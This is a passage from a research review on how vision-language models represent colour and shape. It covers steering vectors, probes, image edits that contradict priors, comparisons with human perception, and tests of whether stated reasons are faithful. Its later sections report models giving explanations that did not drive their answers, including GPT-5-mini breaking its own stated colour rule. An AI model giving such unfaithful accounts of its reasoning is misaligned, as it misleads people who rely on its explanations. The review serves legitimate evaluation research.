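The formula removes the token's projection onto A and adds an equal component along B. If the vectors for red and blue are perpendicular, a token with 3 along red and 0 along blue ends up with 0 along red and 3 along blue.

They ran three tests:

- **Colours in photographs.** There were 60 photographs, ten for each of six colours. The model first had to name the object's colour correctly. The researchers then exchanged that colour for each of the other five, which made 300 trials.
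- **Colour-shape pairs in drawings.** Six colours and six shapes gave 36 pairs, such as "red square", each with its own vector. The drawings contained several objects. After an exchange of A for B, the model had to report that B was present and A absent, and still report a third object, C.
- **Shapes in photographs.** These were ordinary photographs with questions such as "What shape is the sign?", and again only those the model had answered correctly.

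The table gives success rates in per cent. The "filtered probe" vectors keep only the part of each probe vector that lies along the ten main directions in which the vectors for the 36 pairs differ. There are ten directions because six colours can differ from one another in five independent ways, and so can six shapes.

| Test | Vector | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours in photographs | Probe | 3.7 | 61.1 | 3.7 |
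| | Filtered probe | 32.2 | 92.0 | 16.3 |
| | Mean | 84.7 | 88.4 | 95.7 |
| Colour-shape pairs in drawings | Probe | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| | Filtered probe | 44.2 | 46.8 | 17.9 |
| | Mean | 78.1 | 35.9 | 75.3 |
| Shapes in photographs | Probe | 0.3 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| | Filtered probe | 9.3 | 22.0 | 0.9 |
| | Mean | 19.7 | 1.1 | 25.8 |

The mean-based vectors for colour worked well in all three models, although they came from drawings that used one exact shade of each colour. In one example, Qwen described a red rose as blue, but the description was otherwise fluent and relevant.

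Answers about shapes in photographs were much harder to change, and the success rate depended on the shape. With the mean-based vectors, Qwen's answer changed as intended in 86% of trials that started from a star and 1% of those that started from a square. Savietto and colleagues suggest that drawn shapes are too unlike real ones. A triangular road sign is not itself a triangle, whereas red paint and a red drawing have a similar surface colour.

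#### Why an accurate probe can give a useless vector

The colour probes were right on more than 99% of new drawings for every model, but swapping colours along the probe directions changed only 3.7% of answers as intended in Qwen and Gemma. For colour-shape pairs in Qwen, the more accurate of two probes gave worse vectors. The standard probe was 99.9% accurate, but its vectors never worked. A simpler probe that averaged all tokens equally was 88.3% accurate, and its vectors worked 53.5% of the time.

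For example, suppose a model stores whether an object is red in two activations, both about 1 for red objects and 0 for others, but the first is noisy and the second is exact. A probe will rely on the second and classify every object correctly. If the later layers use only the first, steering along the probe's direction doesn't change the answer. The difference between the mean activations for red and other objects is (1, 1), so steering along it changes both activations, including the one that affects the answer.

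The same property makes mean-based vectors less precise. They include everything that differed on average between the red objects and the rest, so a successful exchange doesn't show which part of the vector made it succeed. Savietto and colleagues interpret the success with colour-shape pairs as a sign that the models bind colour to shape by addition. But they averaged over pictures of red squares, so the vector can also contain a part specific to that combination. Steering with a vector built from separate colour and shape parts would be a better test.

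Savietto and colleagues report no control with random vectors. Chance is unlikely to explain the results for colours in photographs, because only the intended colour counted as a success. If a disturbance changed the answer to one of the other five colours at random, it would succeed at most 20% of the time. The failure of the probe vectors also shows that the exchange formula doesn't produce the target colour by itself. However, the probe vectors are not a full control. The formula makes a smaller change when the activations extend less far in the source direction, so the probe vectors may have changed the tokens less.

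### Whether similar vectors lead to errors

The same study compared the concept vectors for the 36 colour-shape pairs with one another. Two vectors are more similar if their objects share a colour or a shape, and which colour or shape they share makes little difference. The additive model predicts this pattern, which holds in all three models.

The researchers also computed vectors for 100 hues at equal steps around a colour wheel. The vectors form an uneven closed loop, with the greens bunched together. Similarity declines as two hues move apart, up to about a quarter of the wheel, then rises again in places. The pattern is nearly the same in all three models, with correlations of at least 0.93. Savietto and colleagues link the bunching to the categories of language, but leave open whether the language model causes it. The bunching could also arise partly because equal steps on this wheel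 don't look equally large to people.

They then tested whether the models made more errors when objects had similar vectors. In a visual search task, the models had to detect whether an object such as a purple heart was among the shapes in a drawing. For each drawing, the researchers found the highest cosine similarity between the vectors for the purple heart and any other object. They grouped the drawings by this value and correlated it with accuracy. The correlation was between −0.90 and −0.97 when the heart was present and between −0.69 and −0.88 when it was absent, so greater similarity went with both more missed hearts and more false detections.

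These correlations are between group averages. Averaging removes most of the variation between drawings, which makes the relationship look stronger. The objects with similar vectors also shared a colour or shape with the target, so any model that confuses objects with a common feature would show this pattern, whether or not the overlap between vectors causes the confusion. Testing for a cause would require making two vectors more or less similar and checking whether the error rate changes with their similarity.

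A colour-matching task gives somewhat better evidence. The model chose which of 4 to 12 coloured squares was closest to a target colour. Its confidence was measured as the score of its answer minus the average score of the others. This confidence had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.84 with how clearly the concept vectors singled out one square, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 when distance on the colour wheel was used instead. But the two measures predicted the chosen square about equally well, with 67% to 75% accuracy, and a colour scale designed to match human vision would have been a stronger baseline than the wheel.

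### Encoded information that the answer does not use

If a probe finds a concept but the model's answer is still wrong, the tester would like to know which concepts the model used to produce that answer. *VisualScratchpad* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for investigating this. The tool applies a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features to each patch's activations in a CLIP image encoder. It then ranks the features by how active they are in the patches the language model attends to while writing a given word. The user can set a feature to zero and run the model again.

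Lim and colleagues describe three errors or ambiguous answers by LLaVA-NeXT:

- Asked whether a cup was on a surface or on a hand, the model answered "surface", although features for knitted gloves were active. It answered correctly when the question mentioned "a hand with a mitten".
- It described an elderly person with a walking frame as sitting. Features for chairs and sitting were active, and after the researchers removed them the answer changed to "standing".
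- It described the well-known duck-rabbit drawing as a duck. Features for rabbits were also active, and it answered "rabbit" once the researchers had removed the duck features and amplified the rabbit ones.

The rabbit example is the clearest case of information that was available but did not determine the answer. The glove example is weaker because the researchers changed the question's wording rather than the activations, and the new wording hinted at the answer. Both are single examples, so they show that such failures occur but not how often.

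The tool also addresses a common problem with removing features: several may encode the same concept, so the model can still use the others when a tester removes one. Lim and colleagues therefore group features that are active for the same words and remove the whole group. This redundancy also makes negative results harder to interpret. When Zhang removed the direction his probe read in the squiggle task, the answers hardly changed, but the model could have used a second copy of the information.

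#### Ranking concepts, then editing the images

Inspecting features one example at a time is slow. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, rank thousands of concepts at once and then use the top ones as hypotheses. CLIP first scores every image for every concept on a list, such as the 20,000 most common English words. For each concept k, a linear regression then finds the direction v_k in the tested model's activations that best predicts CLIP's scores. The importance of the concept is the average slope of the answer along that direction:

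ψ_k = average over images of ∇S(a) · v_k

Here a is the model's activation for an image, S is the log-probability of a chosen answer, such as "malignant", and ∇S(a) measures how a tiny change in each entry of a would change S. A large positive ψ_k means that moving a slightly towards the concept makes the answer more likely. The researchers repeat the calculation on resampled sets of images and keep only the concepts whose importance clearly differs from zero.

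Researchers tested the method on drawings with eight pairs of features, such as red/green and square/circle. They fine-tuned copies of OpenFlamingo-4B so that the models' answers depended on each feature to different degrees, and measured the effect of intervening on the feature. Across all 800 conditions, the correlation between the ranking score and the measured effect was 0.53. It was above 0.6 for every pair except the two for position, left/right and top/bottom, so a low ranking for position is no evidence that the model ignores it.

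The ranking's advantage over simple correlation appeared when a feature went with one answer in training and the other in the test images. The ranking gave the right direction of the feature's effect in 92% of cases. Simple correlation between CLIP's scores and the model's answers did so in 18%, because it picked up the pattern in the test images instead of what the model had learned.

In their study of skin-lesion images, Janizek and colleagues used the ranking only to propose explanations, which they then tested by editing the images by hand. The same two steps would work for basic concepts. If "red" ranks high when a model identifies stop signs, the tester can recolour the signs in the images and see whether the model still recognises them.

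### Images that contradict a prior

Editing the image tests the whole model, from pixels to answer, without requiring an assumption about where the model encodes the concept. The most useful edits make the image contradict the model's prior. If a banana is recolored blue, for example, the correct answer is "blue" but the prior favors "yellow".

In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) made 575 pairs of images of objects that have a typical colour. One image in each pair showed the object in that colour, and the other shifted the hue but kept the texture and shading. Another 877 pairs reversed the usual sizes of two objects, such as a fly larger than a strawberry. For each image, they asked models about the object shown ("What color is this strawberry?") or about such objects in general ("What color are most strawberries?"). For a blue strawberry, the right answers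 are "blue" and "red" respectively. The table shows the percentage of colour questions that three models answered correctly.

| Image | Question | LLaVA-NeXT 7B | Qwen2-VL 7B | Janus-Pro 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual colour | "this" | 82 | 85 | 87 |
| Changed colour | "this" | 82 | 84 | 83 |
| Usual colour | "most" | 84 | 87 | 85 |
| Changed colour | "most" | 38 | 47 | 43 |

When the question was about the object shown, changing its colour lowered accuracy by at most four points. The remaining errors were mostly disagreements over close shades, such as gold and orange. These models therefore used the image to name colours, even when it contradicted the prior. When asked about strawberries in general, they often gave the colour in the picture instead of the usual one. The pattern was the same for sizes. Qwen2-VL was right 94% of the time about the sizes shown in the changed images, but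 23% of the time about the usual sizes.

#### Steering between the image and the prior

Golovanevsky and colleagues also converted the model's activations at each layer into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. When LLaVA-NeXT was shown a blue strawberry and asked what colour most strawberries are, "red" often became likely in the middle and later layers before "blue" overtook it. The researchers conclude that predictions start from priors and shift towards the image, but their counts show that this is not typical of every model. Which colour was more likely, the one expected from priors or the one in the image, switched at some point in 58% of LLaVA-NeXT's colour examples, but in only 25% of Qwen2-VL's and 11% of Janus-Pro's.

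They then built a steering vector from the two questions. For each changed image, they subtracted the activation at the last text token of the "most" question from that of the "this" question, then averaged the differences over the dataset. Adding the vector at several successive layers should move the answer towards the image, and subtracting it should move the answer towards the prior. They steered only examples the model had got wrong. Steering towards the image corrected 90% to 94% of the colour examples and 67% to 86% of the size examples. Steering towards the prior corrected 46% to 57% and 28% to 52%, respectively.

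This vector affects which source of information determines the answer. It makes the answer "blue" for a blue strawberry and "purple" for a purple banana, so the colour itself must come from elsewhere in the model. This result is useful evidence about priors, but it can't show which activations encode "blue". The researchers also took the vector from the dataset they tested it on and reported the layers that worked best, so a new set of objects would be a stricter test.

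### Whether examples in the prompt help

Colour may be an easy case. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, found much stronger priors for leg counts than for colour. Without examples, Qwen3-VL 32B named the colour correctly for 70% of animals in an unusual colour, but counted correctly for only 4% of animals with an unusual number of legs. It counted drawn circles with 94% accuracy, so counting small numbers of objects was not the main obstacle.

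To distinguish a missing ability from one that a prior overrides, Wang and colleagues put solved examples in the prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. If a model miscounts a three-legged peacock's legs as two, but counts correctly after a few examples with other animals, it could already count them. The test images covered leg counts, animal colours, the shapes of traffic signs, the direction an object faces, and the position of one object relative to another. Of the 1,160 images, 650 fitted the prior and 510 contradicted it, and the examples included both kinds where possible.

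The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of a small and a large model from each of three families, first with 0 examples and then with 16. The small Gemma-4 model is E4B.

| Task | Qwen3-VL 4B | Qwen3-VL 32B | Gemma-4 E4B | Gemma-4 31B | Qwen3.5 4B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg count | 30 → 36 | 33 → 54 | 30 → 30 | 42 → 76 | 30 → 26 | 30 → 47 |
| Colour | 87 → 88 | 81 → 92 | 78 → 78 | 84 → 94 | 56 → 49 | 79 → 92 |
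| Shape | 94 → 98 | 88 → 97 | 90 → 89 | 94 → 100 | 23 → 29 | 82 → 99 |
| Direction | 58 → 66 | 78 → 84 | 38 → 44 | 78 → 88 | 64 → 22 | 28 → 73 |
| Relative position | 61 → 61 | 69 → 72 | 53 → 44 | 74 → 73 | 69 → 64 | 72 → 78 |

In the larger models, most of the gain came from images that contradicted the prior. With 16 examples, the largest Qwen3-VL model (235 billion parameters) gained 27 percentage points on those images and 3 on the others. The 32-billion version gained 15 points on the images that contradicted the prior and lost 2 on the others. If the examples had only taught the models how to format an answer, they should have improved on both kinds of image.

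Some results got worse. Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy fell from 92% to 88% for animals in their usual colours, though it rose from 70% to 97% for animals in unusual colours. Examples with unusually coloured animals may make a model more likely to answer with an unusual colour. Qwen3-VL 8B lost 12 points on objects facing in unusual directions.

Without examples, the small Qwen3.5 model named the shapes in simple drawings perfectly, but with 16 examples it was right only 50% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that the many images may have made the prompt too long for the model. This is a flaw in the method because a model can fail after seeing examples even though it has the ability, so only an improvement is informative. The results also varied a lot with the choice of examples, particularly in small models.

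#### Blocking the cue behind the prior

With examples, the models' answers changed, and the models attended less to visual tokens that suggested "peacock" and more to those that suggested "leg". To test whether the "peacock" tokens caused the errors, Wang and colleagues blocked them without giving any examples. As a control, they blocked the same number of random visual tokens.

| Task (Qwen3-VL 32B) | Nothing blocked | Random tokens blocked | Tokens behind the prior blocked |
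|---|---|---|---|
| Leg count | 32.1 | 28.2 | 46.3 |
| Colour | 80.3 | 83.8 | 95.3 |
| Shape | 86.4 | 79.2 | 92.6 |

Blocking random tokens lowered accuracy on shapes by 7 points, so blocking can itself reduce accuracy. Blocking the tokens linked to the prior raised accuracy on all three tasks, and on direction and relative position. The pattern was the same in Gemma-4 31B. These results are good evidence that recognising the animal or the sign contributed to the errors.

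Examples did not reliably help when counting was difficult. With 8 to 16 drawn shapes, which have no usual number as an animal's legs do, accuracy rose for some numbers and fell for others. To answer correctly about a five-legged dog, a model must therefore count the legs accurately and base its answer on that count.

### Colour that a probe reads from grey images

Priors can distort probe results as well as model answers. A probe trained on photographs may detect a banana's colour or just that the object is a banana. To separate the two, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability*, collected images of 708 kinds of object with a typical colour, converted them to grey, and evened out the brightness so that pale objects would not stand out.

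Linear probes were trained to predict an object's typical colour from ten options and tested on kinds of object that were not in the training set, so they could not simply memorise that bananas are yellow. At the best layer of each of five image encoders, the probes were right for 40% to 44% of the objects shown in grey, compared with 14% for always choosing the most common colour. With the original colours, they were right for about 76% to 82%. DINOv2, which learned from images without captions, did as well as CLIP, so the link between objects and colours doesn't have to come from text.

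Grey images might still contain traces of the original colour. To rule this out, Chen and colleagues converted the recoloured images of Golovanevsky and colleagues to grey. Probes could not recover the new colour, such as the blue of a blue strawberry, but they could still predict the strawberry's typical red. In four of the encoders, about 55% to 65% of the colour probe's predictions matched the typical colour of the object that a second probe had identified, even when that identification was wrong.

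A probe can recover "yellow" even if the encoder detected nothing yellow in the image. The encoder may have encoded the kind of object, and the probe may have learned which kinds tend to be yellow. The result also doesn't show that the encoder stores a colour for every object, because a probe could beat the baseline by learning, for example, that flowers are often pink. To study how a model encodes the colour in the picture, the tester should train and test the probe on objects that appear in every colour, such as squares and circles drawn in each one.

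Chen and colleagues also asked three VLMs for the colour of the object in each grey image. Molmo answered "gray" for 23% of the objects, PaliGemma for 17% and mPLUG-Owl for 15%. Priors may have contributed to these low rates, but accepting only "gray" as correct is strict. Evening out the brightness leaves black and white areas in an image, and a person might also call the banana in a black-and-white photograph yellow.

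When asked for the typical colour of each object, PaliGemma gave it for only 4% of the objects, yet a probe on the visual tokens in its language model recovered it for 43%. The information was available, but the model either did not use it or did not express it in the required form.

### Whether steering produces unnatural activations

A serious objection to steering is that it may create activations that no image would produce. Training adjusted the later layers only for activations from real inputs, so their response to other activations may reveal little about how the model normally works. If adding a strong enough "blue" direction to the activations makes the model answer "blue", that doesn't show that the model uses this direction when it processes an image of a blue square.

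One check is to compare the size of the shift with natural differences between objects. If red and blue objects are 3 units apart along the concept vector, and objects of the same colour vary by about 1 unit, shifting a red object's representation 3 units towards blue puts it within the range of real blue objects. The model's answer should change at around that point. If it changes only after a shift of 30 units, the result is doubtful.

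Savietto and colleagues' exchange formula avoids some of this risk because the activation itself determines the strength of the edit. When the two concept vectors are perpendicular and the activation has no component along the target, the exchange leaves the activation's length unchanged. In the strict test with colour-shape pairs, the models' answers still included the third object, so a successful exchange had not disrupted the representation of the whole image. But an activation of normal length can still have an abnormal combination of entries, and the researchers did not test for this.

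Golovanevsky and colleagues compared steered and natural activations in LLaVA-NeXT along the two directions in which they varied most. Steering towards the image moved the activations in nearly the same direction as changing "most" to "this" in the question. Steering towards the prior matched the natural change less well. Other results suggest that the steering was too strong. Changing the question raised the model's attention to the image by 13% on the colour task, and steering raised it much more. The researchers added the steering vector at several consecutive layers, each of which already received the shift from the layer before, so the total change could exceed the natural difference between the questions.

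The ranking method of Janizek and colleagues stays within the normal range because it considers only tiny changes. However, the effect of a tiny change may not predict the effect of turning something fully from red to green, so they compared the method with measured effects.

The best check uses a real image of the intended result. For the red square and blue circle, the tester draws the same picture with a green square and records the model's activations. The steered activations should be closer to these than to the original ones, both at the steered layer and at later layers. The tester can also copy the activations of the green square's patches into the run with the red square. The copied activations come from a real image, but combining them with the rest of the first picture is still artificial. If copying changes the answer to "green" and the concept vector doesn't, the model uses something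 in those patches that the vector doesn't capture. If both change the answer and the model still names the circle's colour correctly, unnatural activations are unlikely to explain the change.

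## Agreement with human perception and the model's stated reasons

A VLM may base its answer on the colour in the image and still call objects red that people would call orange. It may also give a reason that had no influence on its answer. Either way, people who rely on the model will misjudge what it does next. Tests of human agreement check whether the model's concepts match people's, and tests of faithful report check whether its stated reasons influenced its answers.

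### Comparing a model's concepts with people's

A tester can find the boundary between red and orange by showing people colours that run from one to the other in small steps and asking them to name each one. People disagree near the boundary, so the share who answer "red" falls gradually. The tester can plot this share and the model's probability for "red" across the same colours, then compare the colours at which the two curves cross 50%.

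*Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) describes human colour categories as graded and unequal in size. Green, for example, may cover much more of colour space than yellow. A model that divided colour space equally among the categories could name every typical green correctly and still disagree with people about many other greens.

A disagreement over colour names can come from the language model rather than the vision encoder. In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) had five VLMs name 957 colour samples. Some models mostly used basic colour terms, while others systematically added words for lightness. Hue had the most influence on the name, but the language model also affected it, independently of how the VLM processed the image.

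A boundary can also concern how much of an object has to be red for the object to be called red. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) asked five VLMs and 173 people to name the colour of partly coloured line drawings of objects and plain shapes. When colour filled 20% of an object, about 70% of people's answers were "white", but all five models named the colour for most of these objects if it was the object's usual one, such as red for an apple. On plain shapes, the models' answers were close to people's. The models' boundary for "red" therefore depended on the object, unlike people's.

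#### Equal accuracy with different errors

Suppose a person and a model each name 80 of 100 colours correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on about 64 colours and both wrong on 4, so they would match on 68. Cohen's kappa measures how far the actual match exceeds this:

κ = (observed match − expected match) / (1 − expected match)

If the person and the model match on 96 of the 100 colours, κ is (0.96 − 0.68)/0.32, or about 0.88. If they never get the same colour wrong, they match on only 60 and κ is −0.25. Their accuracy is 80% in both cases, but only in the first could the person use their own judgement to predict the model's errors.

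Wang and Varma (2025) found a real case of this in *Computer Vision Models Show Human-Like Sensitivity to Geometric and Topological Concepts*. They used 43 sets of six images, and each set tests one geometric concept. Five images in a set share a property, such as parallel lines, and one lacks it. For each image encoder, they chose the image in each set whose vector was least similar, on average, to the other five.

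EfficientNet, an image classifier, and a version of CLIP were each right 37.8% of the time, almost the same as children aged three to six in an earlier study (37.7%). Wang and Varma also compared accuracy across seven classes of concept, such as symmetry and distance. EfficientNet's accuracy across these classes correlated with adults' at 0.86, while this version of CLIP had the lowest correlation of all eight models. The ranking is tentative because some classes are tiny. The symmetry class has only three concepts, so one more correct answer raises a model's score there by 33 percentage points.

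### "VLM's Eye Examination"

In *VLM's Eye Examination*, Nam, Moon and colleagues (2024) measured how finely two now-old models, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, distinguish colours and shapes. They first fine-tuned the models on practice questions about whether two samples matched, then checked on separate questions that the models could do the task.

In the colour test, one sample was pure red, green or blue, and the other was one of 50,000 colours spread over a colour wheel. The model had to say whether the two were the same. The "sensitivity area of colour" adds up its answers over the wheel:

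SAC(c) = f(c, c₁)A₁ + f(c, c₂)A₂ + … + f(c, c_N)A_N

Here f(c, c_i) is the probability of "yes" when the model compares reference colour c with colour c_i, and A_i is the area that c_i covers on the wheel. If the probability of "yes" were 1 on 5% of the wheel and 0 elsewhere, the SAC would be 5% of the wheel's area. A small SAC means the model distinguishes the reference colour sharply from its neighbours.

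Green had the largest area in both models, meaning that they had the most trouble telling other colours from green. Nam and colleagues traced this to the vision encoders, where similarity to green followed a different pattern from similarity to red or blue. They contrast this with human vision, which is most sensitive to medium wavelengths, often seen as green.

That contrast is doubtful. The colour test measures only the ability to tell two greens apart, which is different from responding strongly to green light. People also apply the word "green" to a large part of colour space, and equal steps may not look equal to them, as with Savietto and colleagues' colour wheel. The models' large green area could therefore be partly human-like. Showing people the same pairs of colours would settle the question.

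For shape, the reference was a circle and the other sample was an ellipse, a regular polygon or a circle of another size. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA was equally likely to answer "yes" and "no" when the ellipse was about 8% narrower than it was long, and the 13-billion-parameter version when it was about 5% narrower. With polygons, this point was at about 11 sides for the smaller model and 15 for the larger one, so the larger model detected subtler differences.

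Both versions use the same vision encoder, so Nam and colleagues attribute the difference to the language model. They also found that the smaller language model was worse at comparing written numbers, and they connect this with its weaker shape judgements. But the experiment doesn't show that one weakness causes the other, or that LLaVA compares shapes by comparing numbers.

### Geometric concepts in two groups of people

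Kosoy, Dahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the components of geometric understanding in Vision Language Models*, used the same 43 sets of images but asked a generative VLM, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to pick the odd one out. They ran each set 20 times with the images in random order. For comparison, they tested 15 adults in the United States and used published results from the Munduruku, an Indigenous people of the Amazon. The Munduruku participants had no formal schooling, so they had not learned the concepts from textbooks.

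The US adults were the most accurate overall, followed by the Munduruku, and Gemini scored lowest on most sets, though all three did much better than the 17% expected from guessing. Gemini was probably trained on far more printed geometric figures than the Munduruku had seen, so exposure to textbooks does not explain this order.

Some of the gap came from differences in the ability to rotate figures mentally. In several sets, the figures appear at different angles, so a person has to rotate them to see, for instance, that one is a mirror image of the rest. Kosoy and colleagues redrew four sets with all six figures at the same angle. People's accuracy hardly changed. Gemini did nearly as well as people when the angle was 90 degrees, worse at other angles, and worst when the angles varied. A low score on the original sets is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept of a mirror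 image.

Kosoy and colleagues also point out that the task has no definitively correct answer, because every image is unique in some way. Gemini may have recognised the intended property but based its choice on a different one. The 20 runs can't show whether this happened, because they repeat the same images and measure only how consistent the choice is.

### Similarity judgements about rocks

Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, got a much more positive result with photographs of 360 rocks from 30 geological categories. They asked VLMs to rate the visual similarity of all 64,620 pairs from 1 to 9, as people had done in earlier research. For CLIP and ordinary image classifiers, they instead measured the distance between the two images' vectors.

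They then used multidimensional scaling to place the rocks in an eight-dimensional space for each model, with similar rocks close together. They rotated each space, and stretched or shrank its dimensions, to match the properties that people had rated. The table gives the correlation between each model dimension and the matching human one. ResNet-50 is a classifier trained without text.

| Property | Qwen2.5-VL 72B | GPT-4o | CLIP | ResNet-50 |
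|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightness | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Grain size | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Roughness | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Shininess | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Organisation | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Colourfulness | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Red–green hue | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Average of all eight dimensions | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

Rotation alone cannot explain the high values, because with 360 rocks and eight random dimensions, even the best-fitting direction would typically correlate with a human property at only about 0.15.

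Hue was the hardest property for most models. When Sanders and colleagues gave GPT-4o's space ten dimensions instead of eight, its correlation for hue rose from 0.32 to 0.80. GPT-4o's ratings therefore reflected hue, but the eight-dimensional space had no dimension that captured it well. A tester who used eight dimensions would have underestimated the agreement on hue, the property that matters most for "red".

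The researchers also tested whether the spaces could predict people's choices in an earlier experiment on learning to sort 120 rocks into ten categories. A standard psychological model predicts these choices from how close each rock is to known members of each category. The model explained 83.5% of the variation in choices when the distances were based on people's similarity ratings, 89.1% with GPT-4o's ratings, and 75.7% with Qwen's, although Qwen had a higher average correlation than GPT-4o in the table.

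Sanders and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's ratings act as a less noisy version of human ones. This is plausible because most pairs had only one or two human ratings. It also makes GPT-4o's result less impressive, since it beat only a sparse sample of human judgement. Its advantage almost disappeared when the psychological model received five more rated properties and could weight every dimension separately (92.7% against 92.1%).

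### Why one comparison is negative and the other positive

The two studies differ in images, concepts and models. Kosoy and colleagues used line drawings and concepts that depend on relations between parts, while most of the rock properties that Sanders and colleagues used describe a surface. Sanders and colleagues tested several models, including GPT-4o, which dates from about the same time as Gemini 1.5 Pro, so model age is unlikely to explain their different results.

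The scoring also differs, and this alone could reverse a result. Suppose a person and a model compare a red square, a blue square and a red circle. The person treats a difference in shape as twice as large as a difference in colour, and the model does the opposite. The person picks the circle as the odd one out and the model picks the blue square, so the model would count as wrong in the odd-one-out task. But both represent colour and shape perfectly, and the method of Sanders and colleagues would stretch one dimension, shrink the other and give a correlation of 1 for both.

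Which score is more useful depends on what people need to predict. If they want to know whether the model distinguishes the same properties as they do, correlations for each dimension are appropriate. If they want to know which image it will choose, the weights matter and the tester should not adjust them. Sanders and colleagues acknowledge that neither method shows that the model and people rely on the same visual evidence.

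### Plausible reasons and faithful reasons

A reason is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it is what determined the answer. Suppose a model says a strawberry is red because "its skin looks red in the picture", but would have given the same answer if the strawberry in the picture were blue. The reason is plausible and describes the picture correctly, but it is unfaithful. The faithful reason would be "strawberries are usually red", although a person looking at the picture might find it odd.

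A tester can check a model's stated reason by changing the feature it mentions. Suppose a model calls a blank octagonal sign a stop sign "because it is red". The tester recolours the sign blue, changes nothing else and asks again. This test doesn't work if the question is about colour itself, because the correct answer then changes with the colour, whatever reason the model gave.

| After the colour change | The model had cited colour | The model had not cited colour |
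|---|---|---|
| The answer changes | The result supports the reason | The stated reasons left out a cause |
| The answer stays the same | The reason is doubtful | The result is consistent with the stated reasons |

If the answer stays the same after the colour changes, the model's stated reason is doubtful but not refuted. The model may have used both the colour and the octagonal shape, either of which was enough for it to answer "stop sign". The tester can check this by measuring the probability of that answer. If it falls from 95% to 70% when the colour changes, colour contributed even though the answer is the same. The tester should also change the shape while keeping the sign red. If that changes the answer, the model's explanation left out a cause.

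*Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) automates this kind of test with an image editor. The scoring instructions in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) give a judge model the features a VLM cited, the edits to those features, and the VLM's answers and explanations before and after the edits. The top score of 5 requires both the new answer and the new explanation to reflect the edited image, so the score measures accuracy as well as faithfulness. For example, a VLM that relied on a sign's red colour but misidentified the sign after it was edited to blue could lose marks, even though its original reason was faithful.

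### What happens when an object disappears

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) removes whole objects, without waiting for the model to cite them. The researchers made about 5,300 pairs of photographs in which an image editor had deleted one object, such as a backpack, and gave them to eight open VLMs. For each pair they measured how far the answer probabilities moved:

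shift = ½ (|p₁ − p′₁| + |p₂ − p′₂| + … + |p_k − p′_k|)

Here p and p′ are the probabilities of the k possible answers before and after the edit. If "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.70 and "no" rises from 0.05 to 0.30, the shift is 0.25. The main score is the correlation between this shift and whether the model's explanations mention the object. A faithful model's explanations should mention the objects whose removal shifts the probabilities most.

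A simpler score counts a failure only when the top answer changes and the explanations do not mention the object. If the answer changes in 4% of pairs, a model whose explanations never mention the object still scores 96%. The researchers found that this score was often close to its maximum because the answer rarely changed, so it hardly distinguished good explanations from bad ones.

Explanations sometimes omitted an object whose removal caused a large shift, or mentioned one whose removal made little difference. Explanations that a model wrote after answering matched the shifts better than step-by-step reasoning that it wrote before answering. This is surprising because only reasoning written before the answer can influence it.

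Editing can leave traces that affect a model, so the researchers also ran photographs through the editor with instructions to preserve their content. Removing an object caused larger shifts than this control did. A manual check of 141 examples found errors in 12% of the edits or their descriptions, and in 8% of the decisions about whether an explanation mentioned the object. Such errors would tend to weaken the correlations.

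A smaller test changed an object's colour but kept its shape and position. It counted any mention of the object, even if the explanation left out colour. For example, after a red cup turned blue, "The cup is on the table" would count. The test therefore does not show whether "because it is red" is a faithful reason.

### Models that break their own colour rules

Nemitz and colleagues tested a stated reason about colour more directly. They asked each model what share of an object's pixels must have a colour before the object counts as that colour. If the model said 50%, it should call an apple "red" when red covers at least half of it and "white" otherwise. No single threshold is correct, so a model can break its own rule without making a factual error.

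GPT-5-mini broke its own stated rule for naming colours in nearly 60% of cases for objects with a strong colour prior. In one example, it stated a threshold of 50%, noted that the apple was mostly white, and answered "red". The models could estimate the coloured share accurately, so misjudging the picture doesn't explain the failures. They broke their rules most often when the colour was the object's usual one, which suggests that the prior influenced the answer, although the stated rule did not mention it.

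The rules also changed with the image. When Qwen3.5-9B was given the image, its average threshold for objects with a strong colour prior rose from 30% when the object had no colour to over 60% when the colour covered all of it. The change was much smaller in GPT-5. Because the threshold depends on the image, it cannot be the fixed rule described in the model's answers.

People did not follow their stated rules literally either. Those who gave a threshold at the start of the survey said 60% on average, but began to call objects coloured at about 33%. For those who gave it at the end, the figures were 52% and 26%. Nemitz and colleagues argue that people were faithful to their rules but overestimated how much of the picture was coloured. In support, they cite earlier evidence of such overestimation and note that the stated and actual thresholds were both lower in the second group. The argument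 is reasonable, although the same gap would count against a model. Asking the same participants to estimate the coloured share of each drawing would test the argument.

### Comparing what drives the answer and the explanation

Some tests edit text instead of the image, either by adding a phrase to the prompt or by altering the model's written reasoning. In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) found that several of these tests rated models either 0% or 100% self-consistent on questions with free-form answers. One difficulty is deciding whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

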